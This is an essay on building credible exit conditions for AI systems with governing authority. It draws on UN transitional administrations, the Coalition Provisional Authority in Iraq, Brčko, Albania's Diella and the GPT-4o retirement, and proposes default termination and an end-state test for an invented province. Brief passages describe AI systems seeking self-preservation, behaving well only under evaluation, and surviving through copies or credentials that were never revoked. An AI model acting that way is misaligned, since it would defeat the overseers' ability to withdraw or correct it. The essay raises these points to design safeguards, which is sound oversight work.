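# Designing credible exit conditions for AI systems that hold governing authority

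## What an AI administrator is, and what past temporary governments can teach about it

An AI administrator is an AI system that a public body has authorised to make binding decisions, such as releasing a cargo, stopping a salary or registering a house in someone's name. The delegating body is the human institution that grants this authority and may end it. An exit condition is a rule that states when and how the authority ends. It is credible if people have good reason to expect the authority to be returned on the agreed terms, even if the system has worked so well that nobody feels an urgent need to replace it.

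Two fields of research can inform the design of such rules. AI safety researchers study how people can correct or shut down a capable system. Scholars of international politics have studied transitional administrations, the temporary governments that international bodies or outside powers have run in places like Kosovo and East Timor. Some of those governments left roughly when they were due to, while others stayed for years or decades.

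### Advising and deciding

Much of the AI in public offices only scores, sorts or drafts, and an official decides. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the use of COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The court let judges consider the score at sentencing if they also received warnings about its limits, but the score could not determine the sentence. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this restriction works as long as the gap in ability between program and judge is modest, because the judge can still reach an independent view of the defendant. COMPAS easily meets that condition. It is a simple statistical model, and Rost cites research in which untrained volunteers with very little information predicted just as well.

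An AI system can be more than an adviser even when a human signs its decisions. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026), a conceptual paper about AI agents, separates setting a goal from choosing, moment by moment, how to pursue it. In its example, an AI system carries out a chief executive's strategy through thousands of small decisions that nobody reviews. The executive keeps the authority on paper but loses most of it in practice. The same can happen in a public office. A customs officer who must countersign 2,000 machine-made releases in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. Whether the officer decides anything depends on how often he refuses and how his superiors respond when he delays the queue.

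Governments also automated binding decisions before the current generation of AI. Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities issue fully automated decisions where a law permits it and the case leaves no room for discretion. People can take this work back fairly easily, since anyone who has the formula can apply it. Discretion makes exit hard, because a system that weighs evidence, sets priorities and settles disputes develops its own practice over time, which its successor has to learn or break with.

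### Albania's "AI minister"

Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI system a governing title. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then a digital assistant on the state's e-Albania portal, as a minister for artificial intelligence that would rid public procurement of corruption. But Article 2 of the presidential decree of 12 September 2025, quoted in Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*, makes the Prime Minister responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of Diella. The government's cabinet list names Rama and sixteen ministers, and mentions Diella only among Rama's duties. A month after the decree, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), there was no evidence that the system had a real decision-making role, and the government had disclosed nothing about its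 training data, code or human supervisors.

Thirty-nine opposition deputies asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the clauses about Diella in this decree and in the decree that appointed the ministers. The Court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the Court reasoned that Diella is an AI platform with no legal personality or capacity to act independently. The Court described it as a tool for processing data faster in public tenders and found that neither decree appoints it to the Council of Ministers.

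*Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) shows that the Court never reached the merits, so its decision does not amount to approval of an AI minister. The Court held that the clauses concern one person, the Prime Minister, and lay down no general rule, so it could not review them in the abstract. It also held that the deputies lacked standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers. Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented, arguing that the Court should have ruled on the substance because the office of minister requires a natural person who carries political and legal responsibility.

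On the Court's reasoning, the body or official to whom the law gives a power always signs and answers for decisions made under it. According to the English summary in Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026), using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. Rama had told the UN General Assembly much the same two weeks earlier. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported him as saying that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that every decision with public effect must still have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be held to account.

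The clauses as reported set no term for Diella and no procedure for withdrawing it, and the press accounts of the judgment mention neither. Presumably the Prime Minister, who answers for the system's functioning, can also stop it. The Court also required public bodies in general to be able to suspend an AI system when there is a risk that someone has manipulated or compromised its data. Little existing law supported that requirement at the end of 2025. KShH and SCiDEV (2025), an Albanian human rights group and a policy centre, found that the country's existing instruments on AI gave technical guidance but imposed no clear legal duties and no oversight mechanism. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar borrows, sued over the use of her image and asked a Tirana court to suspend Diella. The court refused to suspend the system immediately but let her case proceed, according to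 Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026).

If the Court has described it correctly, Diella is a tool that officials use, not an AI administrator. Ending its "term" would raise no constitutional question because it holds no authority to give back.

### Rost's specification

For an account of what real delegation might look like, one has to turn to theory. Rost, writing in April 2026, specifies what he calls bounded superintelligent authority, and requires all of the following:

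1. An artificial system fills a defined role in a structure with several levels of government, and its abilities substantially exceed those of any human or human institution across many matters of government.
2. A constitution limits its authority to a stated domain, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty.
3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything they have not explicitly delegated.
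4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role through override mechanisms that the constitution lays down.
5. The arrangement lapses into question at regular intervals, when human institutions must reauthorise it.

This is a thought experiment, and Rost does not propose an implementation or claim that a system meeting the five conditions would be feasible or desirable. He assumes that the system at least tries to carry out its mandate, because otherwise questions of institutional design would hardly arise.

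Human override and periodic reauthorisation are the parts that concern exit. For override, Rost requires more than a legal right to shut the system down. The shutdown must also work technically, and an identifiable human institution must hold the power to order it and be capable of using that power. A council that could switch off its customs system only after auditing ten million transactions would have an override in law but not in practice. The five conditions do not specify how often reauthorisation is required, what happens if the vote never takes place, or who takes over the work the day after a refusal.

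The rest still holds without the first condition, because a government can become dependent on a system that isn't superhuman. An ordinary system that has done a job for two years may be hard to remove if the people who used to do that job have found other work. Rost's more pessimistic conclusions, including his argument that safeguards fail together once overseers can no longer judge a system for themselves, apply most strongly to superhuman systems.

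### How temporary governments have ended

Rost's precedent for handing power back is the Roman dictatorship. In an emergency, the Senate could have a dictator appointed with full authority for at most six months to preserve the existing constitutional order. In the classic story, Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Modern temporary governments have a messier record, but they are closer to the case of a delegated administrator because others wrote their mandates and were supposed to end them.

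| Territory and body | Mandate | Powers | Planned end | Actual end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia: Office of the High Representative | Dayton peace agreement, 1995 | Oversees the civilian side of the peace; since 1997 can impose laws and dismiss officials | No date in 1995; in 2006 its sponsors chose June 2007 | Still open at the end of 2025 |
| Kosovo: UN mission (UNMIK) | Security Council resolution 1244, June 1999 | All legislative and executive authority, and the courts | Twelve months at first, then on until the Council decided otherwise | Lost most functions after Kosovo declared independence in 2008; still in being at the end of 2025 |
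| East Timor: UN transitional administration (UNTAET) | Security Council resolution 1272, October 1999 | All legislative and executive authority, and the courts | 31 January 2001 | 20 May 2002, at independence |
| Eastern Slavonia: UN transitional administration (UNTAES) | Erdut Agreement, November 1995; Security Council resolution 1037, January 1996 | Governed the region during its return to Croatia | Twelve months, with up to twelve more if a party asked | 15 January 1998 |
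| Gaza: Board of Peace | Security Council resolution 2803, November 2025 | Transitional administration; sets the framework for rebuilding and coordinates its funding | 31 December 2027, unless the Council acts first | Date not yet reached |

Bosnia differs from the other cases because the High Representative works above a functioning state rather than replacing it. The table includes the office because it can make law by decree, and because its sponsors chose a closing date and then let the date pass without closing it.

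One common explanation for late exits is the administrator's self-interest. Missions employ people, and closing a mission takes away jobs, budgets and status. Even without those motives, staff who have spent three years building a court system can usually see a reason to spend a fourth. Rost points to a wider literature in which unelected bodies develop their own authority and expand their mandates beyond what their creators intended. This probably explains some of the growth of tasks inside missions, but it explains less well why some missions left and others did not. The United Nations ran Eastern Slavonia, East Timor and Kosovo within a few years of one another, with similar staff on similar terms, and two of the three missions closed in under three years. In Bosnia, Christian Schwarz-Schilling, the High Representative in 2006, favoured closing his office, but his sponsors postponed the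 closure.

Disagreement among sponsors fits the table better. Before the UN arrived in Eastern Slavonia, Croatia and the local Serb leadership had signed an agreement to return the region to Croatia. In August 1999, East Timor's population had voted against staying with Indonesia, and Indonesia had accepted the result. In both places the administrators knew what they were handing over to. Resolution 1244 left Kosovo's final status open, and the permanent members of the Security Council have never agreed on it. The mission continued unless the Council decided to end it, so any permanent member could keep it going with a veto.

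Local leaders can also obstruct an exit. If departure depends on an agreement among politicians, any of them can hold it up, and some may want the administrator to stay because a foreign official who imposes an unpopular law spares them from voting for it. Bosnia is the usual example. Since 2008, the Office of the High Representative there has been able to close only once a list of conditions is met, and meeting them requires the cooperation of leaders who have often had reason to withhold it. Not all local leaders want a delay, however. Timorese leaders spent much of 2000 complaining that the UN was handing over power too slowly.

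Five cases are too few to show which explanation matters most, especially since the causes can reinforce one another. For example, a local leader who wants to stall is more likely to succeed when the sponsors disagree. But the table suggests that an agreed end state matters more than the administrator's motives.

Dominik Zaum, a scholar of international relations, argued in *The Norms and Politics of Exit* (2009) that norms of self-determination and self-government, by contrast, press administrators to leave. Since decolonisation, foreign rule has had to be justified, and the accepted justification is that it prepares people to rule themselves. Each added year makes this less convincing to the population and to the sponsors' own publics. Zaum's point helps explain why even missions with vast powers describe themselves as temporary. But these norms do not settle which community should govern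 which territory, which was what the parties in Kosovo were arguing about.

### What carries over to an AI system

An AI system has no salary or career to protect, so it lacks ordinary self-interest. But AI safety researchers have argued that a system pursuing almost any goal may have reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help with the goal. The people around the system also have their own interests. They draw salaries, contractors want their contracts renewed, and agencies want to stay important. Such interests may be at issue in Albania, where the agency that developed Diella is under investigation over an alleged but unproven bid-rigging scheme, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

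Sponsor disagreement and local obstruction would be almost the same problems under an AI administrator, because both come from how people behave. Donors who cannot agree on what should follow a foreign administrator will not find it easier to agree when the administrator is an AI. Politicians who liked being able to blame a High Representative may well feel the same way about an AI system.

The pressure that Zaum describes may be weaker on an AI administrator. People resent foreign rule, with its flags, soldiers and a governor with an accent, but a payroll system that pays on the right day provokes no such feeling. Rama's statement at the UN suggests that a norm against machine rule may be forming, but it does not yet have anything like the decades of anticolonial politics behind the norm against foreign rule. Rost makes a related point about the Roman dictator, who gave power back partly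 because, unlike an AI system, he lived among people who expected it and could make him suffer for refusing.

AI administrators seem easier to test than past temporary governments. Nobody could rehearse East Timor's independence, but engineers can run a customs system through a thousand simulated handovers, with power cuts, forged documents and a hostile council, before it handles real cargo. It is uncertain how well good conduct in simulation predicts good conduct in office, since a system could in principle behave well under evaluation and differently once deployed.

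An AI administrator is also harder to remove than the head of a UN mission, who goes home when the mission closes, because an operator can delete one copy of the system and leave others running on a contractor's servers or in a ministry's backup. Speed can make exit harder too. *Delegation Without Living Governance* cites an old result from control theory, that feedback works only if the observer can see and respond in time, and concludes that rules written in advance cannot govern a system that outruns its overseers. That seems too strong as a general claim, because a daily spending limit is written in advance and binds a fast system as well as a slow one. But the concern still applies to decisions that no simple limit can capture.

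Whoever controls the records after a handover holds much of the power of the office. In past administrations, local clerks typed many of the files and knew where they were. An AI system, however, may hold the only complete version of a register, and the reasons behind each entry, in a form that no clerk has ever used.

### A province to try things out on

The following case is invented so that each mechanism can be tried on the same facts. War has damaged a province of one million people and scattered its civil service. The provincial council and a group of foreign donors, acting together as the delegating body, authorise an AI system to run customs, the public payroll and the land registry for 24 months. A special statute gives the system's decisions legal force without a human signature. The system is therefore an AI administrator in the full sense, and the Albanian Court's reasoning would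 probably rule it out. The successor, the human institution that is to take over the authority, is the province's own administration, which starts with a few offices and few staff.

The system values each cargo at the border, sets the duty, and releases or holds the goods. These duties pay for much of the provincial budget. The system also decides who counts as a teacher, nurse or police officer for the payroll, and pays them every month. In the land registry, it records sales and rules on rival claims to the same plot. Many of these claims come from families who fled and returned to find someone else living in their house.

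The donors are paying for the arrangement and want clean accounts. The council wants its own people back in the customs houses, where the money is, and some of its members would rather people blamed a machine for the land rulings. The contractor that maintains the system would like its contract renewed. The teachers have just been paid on time for six months, for the first time in years.

The three services also differ in how easily a successor can repair a mistake. The pay office can correct a missed salary the following month, and customs can refund a duty. A wrong entry in the land registry is harder to repair, because by the time anyone notices, the new owner may have built on the plot, mortgaged it or sold it to somebody who knew nothing about the error.

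## Defining what counts as the end of authority

Suppose the province's 24 months run out and the council lets the system's authority lapse. The next morning, a human officer signs every customs release, but she takes each cargo's value from a table the system wrote. She cannot edit the table because only the contractor has the password. When a shipment looks odd, she consults the same system, which the province now rents as an adviser. The system no longer has legal authority, but its table still determines the duty on a truckload of cement, and the amount is the same as the day before.

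The delegating body has to define what counts as an exit before it designs anything else, since both an expiry date and a certifier depend on that definition. Chesterman (2003), in *You, the People*, a study of UN transitional administrations, argues that unclear political objectives lead to unclear mandates. He quotes Jacques Paul Klein, who ran the mission in Eastern Slavonia on a mandate of thirteen sentences. Klein could reduce it to six quantifiable objectives, so his mission could tell when it had finished. In Bosnia, by contrast, the UN protection force had worked under at least 70 Security Council resolutions, and the Dayton agreement ran to 150 pages and eleven annexes. Klein's mandate was short partly because the parties had already agreed where the region would go, so a shorter mandate alone would not have been enough in Bosnia.

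### Four things that have to end

An administrator's legal power is its right to make decisions that bind people. Its technical access is its practical ability to act, through passwords, payment keys and running copies of its software. Its past decisions, including rules, rulings and appointments, can stay in force after it has gone. Officials may also keep depending on its advice even when nothing obliges them to follow it.

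A withdrawal can end any one of these and leave the others in place. Residual authority is the influence over public decisions that an administrator keeps after its formal exit. International administrators kept different amounts of residual authority after their exits from Iraq, Brčko and Kosovo.

### Iraq: the orders stayed law

Britain kept treaty rights in Iraq after its mandate there ended in 1932. The American-led Coalition Provisional Authority governed Iraq until 28 June 2004, when its last order thoroughly ended its legal power. *CPA Order 100 on Transition of Laws, Regulations, and Orders* (2004) transferred the powers of the Authority's administrator, Paul Bremer, to the Iraqi Prime Minister. It also replaced the Authority's budget director with the Iraqi Minister of Finance in the rules on state salaries, and ended every clause that put a ministry under the Authority's direction.

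The Authority's orders, however, stayed law under Article 26 of Iraq's interim constitution until an Iraqi legislature repealed or changed them. Order 100 rescinded ten of them and edited more than thirty others. It did not change Order 17, which gave coalition forces and other foreign personnel broad immunity from Iraqi courts. Order 100 also abolished the Judicial Review Committee, which the Authority had set up to vet judges, but preserved all the committee's decisions, including its removals of judges.

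The Coalition Provisional Authority issued more than a third of its orders in its final months. Bremer counted 64 in a cable sent after the drafting of the interim constitution, when the Authority had just finished reviewing what else it meant to issue before it left, and the last order was number 100. In a commentary written before the handover, the Carnegie Endowment (2008) objected that the Authority had drafted most of its orders in secret and issued almost all of them in English, with Arabic translations only after they took effect. Ayatollah Sistani, Iraq's most influential Shia cleric, had already said that a new government should not feel bound by decisions taken under occupation.

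The Authority defended leaving its orders in force on the grounds of continuity. The orders dealt with the budget, the central criminal court, the stock exchange and the army's chain of command, and if all of them had lapsed at the handover, Iraqi officials would have had to work without rules in each of these fields until someone wrote new ones. An Iraqi legislature could also repeal any order it disliked. But an order stayed in force unless legislators did the work of repealing it, and to do that they had to know it existed. According to *Occupation of Iraq*, a collection of the Authority's legal acts, several never appeared on the Authority's website or in Iraq's official gazette.

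The orders had less force in practice than on paper. According to GJPI, a project on Iraqi law, lawyers and judges increasingly put off applying the Authority's laws and preferred the older Iraqi version where the two conflicted. Residual authority of this kind depends on people willing to carry it out.

### Brčko: supervision suspended

Brčko is a small self-governing district in north-east Bosnia that both halves of the country claimed after the war. From 1997 an international supervisor could issue orders there that overrode any conflicting law. On 31 August 2012 the supervisor, Roderick Moore, closed his office and wrote to every household. In *A Message from Supervisor Roderick Moore to the People of Brcko* (Moore, 2012), he promised that his team would issue no more binding orders and would stop attending government sessions. He added that he would remain supervisor "with the same authority",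 though he did not expect to need it.

The legal text is the *Supervisory Order Regulating the Status of Legal Acts issued by Brcko Supervisors* (2012) from the Office of the High Representative (OHR), which Moore, also OHR's principal deputy, signed the same day. By then supervisors had issued 132 orders. The District Assembly gained the right to amend or repeal laws that those orders had enacted, but not the orders themselves. District institutions could not lift a dismissal or ban that a supervisor had imposed on a person or company. They also could not regulate matters that a supervisor had settled permanently, such as the use of the two halves' laws inside the District, which a 2006 order had ended. Moore kept the right to resume his functions at any time, at his own discretion.

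Until supervision formally ended, only the supervisor could lift a dismissal made by an earlier supervisor, and he had just closed his office in the town. A later notice on the OHR website states that the right to interpret and amend past orders has passed to the District, but it omits the order's exceptions. Anyone who relied on the notice rather than the order would have got the terms of the exit wrong.

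There was a case for keeping some power in reserve, since it may protect a weak successor from its neighbours. In late 2011 the conflict-research organisation Crisis Group had proposed ending supervision but keeping the arbitral tribunal that created it, so that the tribunal could reopen supervision if Republika Srpska, the Serb-run half of Bosnia, gravely violated the District's autonomy. That proposal had a stated trigger and left the decision to the tribunal, whereas Moore's order let the supervisor decide whether to return. An AI administrator on Moore's terms would be a dormant copy with working passwords and the right to reactivate itself. If a province wants a reserve power, only the delegating body should be able to use it.

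### Kosovo: supervision ended, international judges stayed

Kosovo declared independence in 2008 under the supervision of a group of states that recognised it. On 10 September 2012 those states declared the supervision over. In *Statement on the End of Kosovo's Supervised Independence*, Obama (2012) welcomed the news that it "has come to an end". Kosovo's Assembly removed the supervision clauses from the constitution the same day, and the settlement drawn up by the UN envoy Martti Ahtisaari no longer overrode the constitution.

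Three days earlier, the Assembly had ratified an exchange of letters that kept the EU's rule-of-law mission, EULEX, in Kosovo until 14 June 2014. Its mandate did not change, according to the United Nations (2012). EULEX had some 1,250 international legal experts and police. DW reported at the time that EULEX's judges, prosecutors and police could keep working with immunity because the constitution allowed foreign missions with executive powers. NATO's force also stayed. *Kosovo (almost) independent* (2012), an analysis from the Polish research centre OSW, treats the closure as formal because foreign governments could still influence Kosovo's government through the missions and the country's reliance on outside money.

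Arsim Bajrami, who worked on the amendments, answered in Eurasia Review's *Kosovo Finalises Amendments For Supervision End* that Kosovo's own institutions had invited EULEX. An elected assembly had approved the invitation, which had an end date. Withdrawing the judges in September would also have interrupted their cases. This makes the EULEX arrangement easier to defend than the locked orders in Brčko, although a government that depends on EU money is in a weak position to refuse EU judges.

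The same UN report describes a different remnant, this one from Serbia's earlier rule. Thirteen years after Serbia lost control of Kosovo, Belgrade still held land records that Kosovo needed, and the two sides were arranging for the EU to pay for copies. A pilot project to copy the civil registers, covering a single municipality, had just delivered 359 certified copies. Someone buying land in Pristina might still need a document from Serbia's archive, even though Serbia had no legal power over the sale.

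### What may stay in force

The continuity argument is sound for decisions about particular people, who should not lose a salary or a court judgment because the body that granted it has dissolved. The argument is weaker for general rules, which affect every future case, and weaker still for rules the successor cannot change.

The delegating body can ask whether the successor could end anything that remains, acting alone and without an excessive burden. The permanent orders in Brčko fail this test because no District institution could amend or repeal them. Iraq's new government had the legal power to repeal the orders it inherited, but a new government with a hundred orders to review, some unpublished, will leave most in place. A better default is for individual decisions to stand, subject to appeal, and for general rules to lapse after a short delay unless the successor adopts them in its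 own name. The delay prevents the legal vacuum that the Coalition Provisional Authority feared.

### What an AI system can leave behind

Withdrawing an AI administrator's legal power is probably simpler than ending its technical access, since a statute can lapse on a set date. The system will have held passwords, keys for signing documents and permission to move money, and it may have issued further keys to other programs. Asking for the keys back does little to end its access, because they can be copied. The successor has to replace every credential that the system or its contractor could have seen.

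Running copies are harder to account for, and deleting all of them may be a mistake. A court hearing an appeal over a house two years later may need to know why the system ruled as it did, and an archived copy could help reconstruct that. The delegating body could keep one copy, disconnected from the province's networks. It should also define "shut down" in the contract. OpenAI, for instance, considers a model shut down when it no longer accepts requests through the company's standard developer interface, but some customers may be able to keep using it after that date by arranging dedicated capacity.

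The system's rules may exist only in code. Suppose it has learned to hold cargo from one port and has written that rule into the inspection program. Even if the council repealed every customs regulation on paper, the program would keep applying the rule to every truck until someone found and removed it, whereas Iraqi judges could choose not to apply an unpopular order. The province therefore needs to get an inventory of what the system wrote, in software as well as in regulations, while the system and its contractor still have a duty to supply it.

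If the only complete land register sits on the contractor's servers, the province must ask the contractor's permission, or pay its price, to find out who owns what. Kosovo had the same problem with Belgrade. The province needs its own copy of the register, and its clerks must be able to search it and read the reasons for each ruling without the system's help.

The advisory contract resembles the invitation to EULEX, and a province may have good reasons to sign one, particularly if its staff have lost practice in the work. But officials who have watched the system decide for two years may go on approving whatever it proposes. Switching the adviser off for a week would test this better than measuring how often officials agree with it, since the advice may be good. If cargo still moves and officials can still explain their valuations, they are probably deciding for themselves. The contract should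 at least bar the system from changing any record and have its own end date.

### The return of GPT-4o

Users can also get a withdrawn AI system restored. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI gave no notice period; the software developer Simon Willison recorded that older models disappeared from each account as GPT-5 arrived. Users protested within hours. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and on 12 August he announced that all of them had it again (Willison, 2025). He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal.

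*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around the removal. About 13 per cent described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27 per cent expressed attachment to it as a companion. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they cannot show what most users thought, but they suggest that a small number of people may be enough to make a protest visible.

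These accounts don't suggest that GPT-4o did anything to bring about its own return. It didn't have to, because people who missed it pressured a company that wanted to keep them as customers. Its manner did matter, though. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to emotion can lead its users to oppose its retirement. If so, a system could become hard to remove without trying to stay, because its developers made it pleasant to use.

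OpenAI did not reverse its later retirement of GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth, but that newer models now offered more control over tone and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Two weeks is not obviously "plenty of notice", and protest continued. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts under the protest's hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. The warning, the better substitutes and the smaller number of users may all have helped the retirement last, but one case is not enough to separate their effects.

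Even then, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in stages. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, some business customers kept it in their customised chatbots until 3 April 2026. ChatGPT's voice feature continued to use a similar base model. In November 2026, outside developers could still use two versions of GPT-4o, which were due to shut down on 14 January 2027, more than seventeen months after the first withdrawal.

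The province's teachers have a stronger reason to protest than most ChatGPT users had. If the first payroll under human control is late, they may well demand the AI system back, and council members who never wanted the responsibility will be glad to agree. The council must be free to bring it back, but it should have to make a new grant of authority with a new term, rather than just have the contractor switch the system on again.

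### An end-state test for the province

The delegating body can write the test into the statute before the system starts work. Authority over a service has ended when every entry in that service's column is true. The periods and sample sizes are illustrative.

| | Customs | Payroll | Land registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A named officer values each cargo and can release or hold it without consulting the system | The provincial pay director approves the staff list and each month's payments | A registrar records sales; a human tribunal rules on rival claims |
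| Who holds the keys | The customs office, which has replaced every old credential | The finance office, which alone can authorise bank transfers | The registry, which has the full register and case files on its own servers |
| Which AI-made rules lapse | Valuation tables and inspection criteria, after 60 days unless the customs office adopts them | Rules on who qualifies for pay, after 60 days unless the council adopts them; people already on the list stay until an official removes them | Rules for weighing evidence, at once for undecided claims; finished rulings stand, but the losing side can appeal to the tribunal |
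| What an outsider checks after 90 days | Tries the old credentials; picks 50 releases at random and asks officers to explain the values | Watches a full monthly payment with the contractor's connection cut | Picks 50 plots and asks clerks for each file and the reasons behind it, without the system's help |

The land registry gets no 60-day delay because its mistakes are the hardest to repair. The tribunal can leave a disputed claim undecided for a few weeks with little harm, but customs officers cannot leave trucks at the border while they write a new valuation table. If the province has hired the system as an adviser, the outsider should also see each service do a week's work with the adviser switched off.

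A council could defeat part of the test by adopting all the system's rules in a single vote without reading them. The law cannot make politicians read the rules, and a council may honestly conclude that the old rules are good. Asking officers to explain individual valuations gives some protection, because an officer who can only point to the table has not really taken over the decision.

The outsider also cannot prove that no copy of the system survives on a forgotten server. The test therefore relies more on loss of access than on deletion, because a copy without working credentials, current data or legal force cannot release a cargo or pay a salary.

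Each service can pass or fail separately, so problems with the registry need not delay the handover of customs. A failure on day 90 obliges the province and the contractor to fix whatever is missing. It does not restore the system's legal power, because a contractor could then prolong that power by withholding a password.

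## Setting an expiry date that takes effect by default

The province can apply the end-state test once the system has gone, but something must first trigger its departure. Suppose the council meets on the last evening of the 24th month and doesn't vote. Under default termination, the system's authority lapses at midnight because nobody has renewed it, and a human officer has to open the customs post in the morning. Under default continuation, the system keeps valuing cargo until somebody gathers the votes to stop it.

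Default continuation and default termination can use the same review date and voting procedure. Under default continuation, people who want to end the system's authority need a majority, while under default termination, people who want to keep it do. Suppose four of the council's nine members want to end the authority, four want to keep it and one is absent. Neither side has the five votes it needs, so the authority continues under the first rule and ends under the second.

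The more people who have to agree to a change, the more it matters whether a measure expires or continues by default. The UN Security Council is an extreme case, because a substantive decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members.

### Kosovo and the reverse veto

Under resolution 1244, the UN mission in Kosovo continues until the Council decides to end it, so any permanent member can keep it going by vetoing any resolution to end it. International lawyers call this a reverse veto. The UN's sanctions on Iraq had no end date either. By the late 1990s France and Russia wanted to ease them, but the United States and Britain could keep them in place, and most lasted until 2003.

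Western governments had a respectable reason for wanting the Kosovo clause. If the mission had needed a new vote every year, either Russia or China could have ended it with a veto. In February 1999, China had vetoed the renewal of the UN force in neighbouring Macedonia, weeks after Macedonia recognised Taiwan.

By 2026 the United States and Russia had switched positions on the mission. In April the US representative, Tammy Bruce, told the Council that it no longer had any governing, military or mediating role, and urged the countries that pay for it to reconsider, according to Telegrafi's *SHBA kërkon mbylljen e UNMIK-ut në Kosovë*. China wanted it to continue. On 20 October the United States again asked for closure while Russia asked for a stronger mission, as *Sednica SB UN o Kosovu* (2026) reported. More than 27 years after its initial twelve months began, the mission still existed in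 late 2026 and needed no vote to continue into December. Russia can now rely on the clause to protect the mission from an American veto, as Western countries once relied on it against a Russian veto.

Members who cannot close a mission can still try to shrink it. In the FCDO statement *We continue to call on Kosovo and Serbia to resolve outstanding disagreements*, Britain called a strategic review overdue and wanted a proposed 8.6 per cent budget cut to bring real efficiencies. Cutting its budget would be a poor way to end an AI administrator, because a council that could agree to reduce the system's maintenance but not to remove it would leave it with full legal power and worse software.

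### The arithmetic of five vetoes

A simple model shows how much the default can matter. Suppose each of five veto holders has a 20 per cent chance of blocking any proposed change, independently of the others and of its own past decisions. The chance that none of them blocks a given change is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

Under default continuation, the proposed change is to end the authority, so the authority survives a review if at least one member blocks. This has a probability of 1 − 0.33 = 0.67, and the authority survives five reviews with probability 0.67⁵, about 14 per cent. Under default termination, the proposed change is renewal, so the authority survives a review only if nobody blocks. It survives five with probability 0.33⁵, about 0.4 per cent. With the same voters and the same chance of blocking, the authority is about 36 times as likely to survive five reviews under default continuation.

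Real vetoes are not independent. Allies vote together, governments trade one vote for another, and a government that blocks a change this year will usually have the same reasons next year. At the other extreme, each member could make up its mind once and never change it:

| Chance that authority survives | One review | Three reviews | Five reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default continuation, members decide afresh each time | 67% | 30% | 14% |
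| Default termination, members decide afresh each time | 33% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Default continuation, members never change their minds | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Default termination, members never change their minds | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If members' positions are fixed, holding more reviews achieves nothing. When the authority continues by default, it never ends if one member opposes closure at the start. Kosovo looks much more like this than like five independent decisions.

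The model also leaves out what members want. Russia would veto the Kosovo mission's closure but presumably not its renewal, and the United States might do the opposite. When members hold firm views like these, knowing the default is nearly enough to predict the result.

### When nobody can agree on a renewal

Default termination can go wrong when the parties who must renew a mandate cannot agree on the terms. The UN mission in Western Sahara, which monitors a ceasefire and was supposed to organise a referendum, needs a new mandate each time the old one runs out. Its mandate ran to 31 October 2026. The United States proposed a one-year extension that would end peacekeeping functions in April 2027 and support Morocco's plan to keep the territory under its sovereignty. Eleven of the fifteen Security Council members voted for the draft, but Russia vetoed it, according to Deutschlandfunk's *UNO-Friedenseinsatz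 im Westsahara-Konflikt vor dem Aus* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Russia and the US blocked each others resolutions on Western Sahara* (2026) reported that Russia's own draft, a plain one-year extension, got three votes.

Both drafts would have kept a UN mission for a time, but the mandate expired without a renewal. Morocco welcomed the result and wanted the mission's staff and equipment out within days. A deadline gives bargaining power to whoever would gain from a lapse and tempts everyone else to attach other demands to the renewal. In the province, a donor might refuse to extend the payroll system until the council awards a port contract to a company the donor favors. The statute can reduce this risk by fixing the text and length of any renewal in advance, so that the delegating body votes only yes or no.

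Even so, default termination seems the better rule for an AI administrator, because people notice sooner when the rule produces the wrong result. If the authority lapses when most people wanted to keep it, trucks queue at the border the next morning and the council can grant it again. If it continues when most people wanted it to end, nothing visible happens while the officials who could have taken over find other jobs.

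### Deadlines that everyone expects to move

An expiry date does little if everybody expects a renewal. The UN force in southern Lebanon began in 1978 with a six-month mandate, and the UN Security Council kept renewing it for decades. In August 2025 the Council extended it "for a final time", to 31 December 2026, after the United States made clear it would not support another extension, according to TRT World's *UNSC approves final renewal of Lebanon peacekeeping mission*. Because the mandate would lapse unless renewed, a single veto holder could end the mission by blocking an extension, but for most of the mission's life none chose to.

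*Peacekeeping Exit Strategy* (Stambaugh 2001), a paper by a US Air Force colonel, argues for deadlines but warns that they work only if they are credible. People give up or assume an extension if the deadline is too short, and nobody hurries if it is too long. Stambaugh says the first American deadline for leaving Bosnia was arguably too short, and the United States later abandoned its deadline strategy there. He would allow extensions only as rare exceptions, and considers it a warning sign if anyone argues for one before about the third year of a four-year mission.

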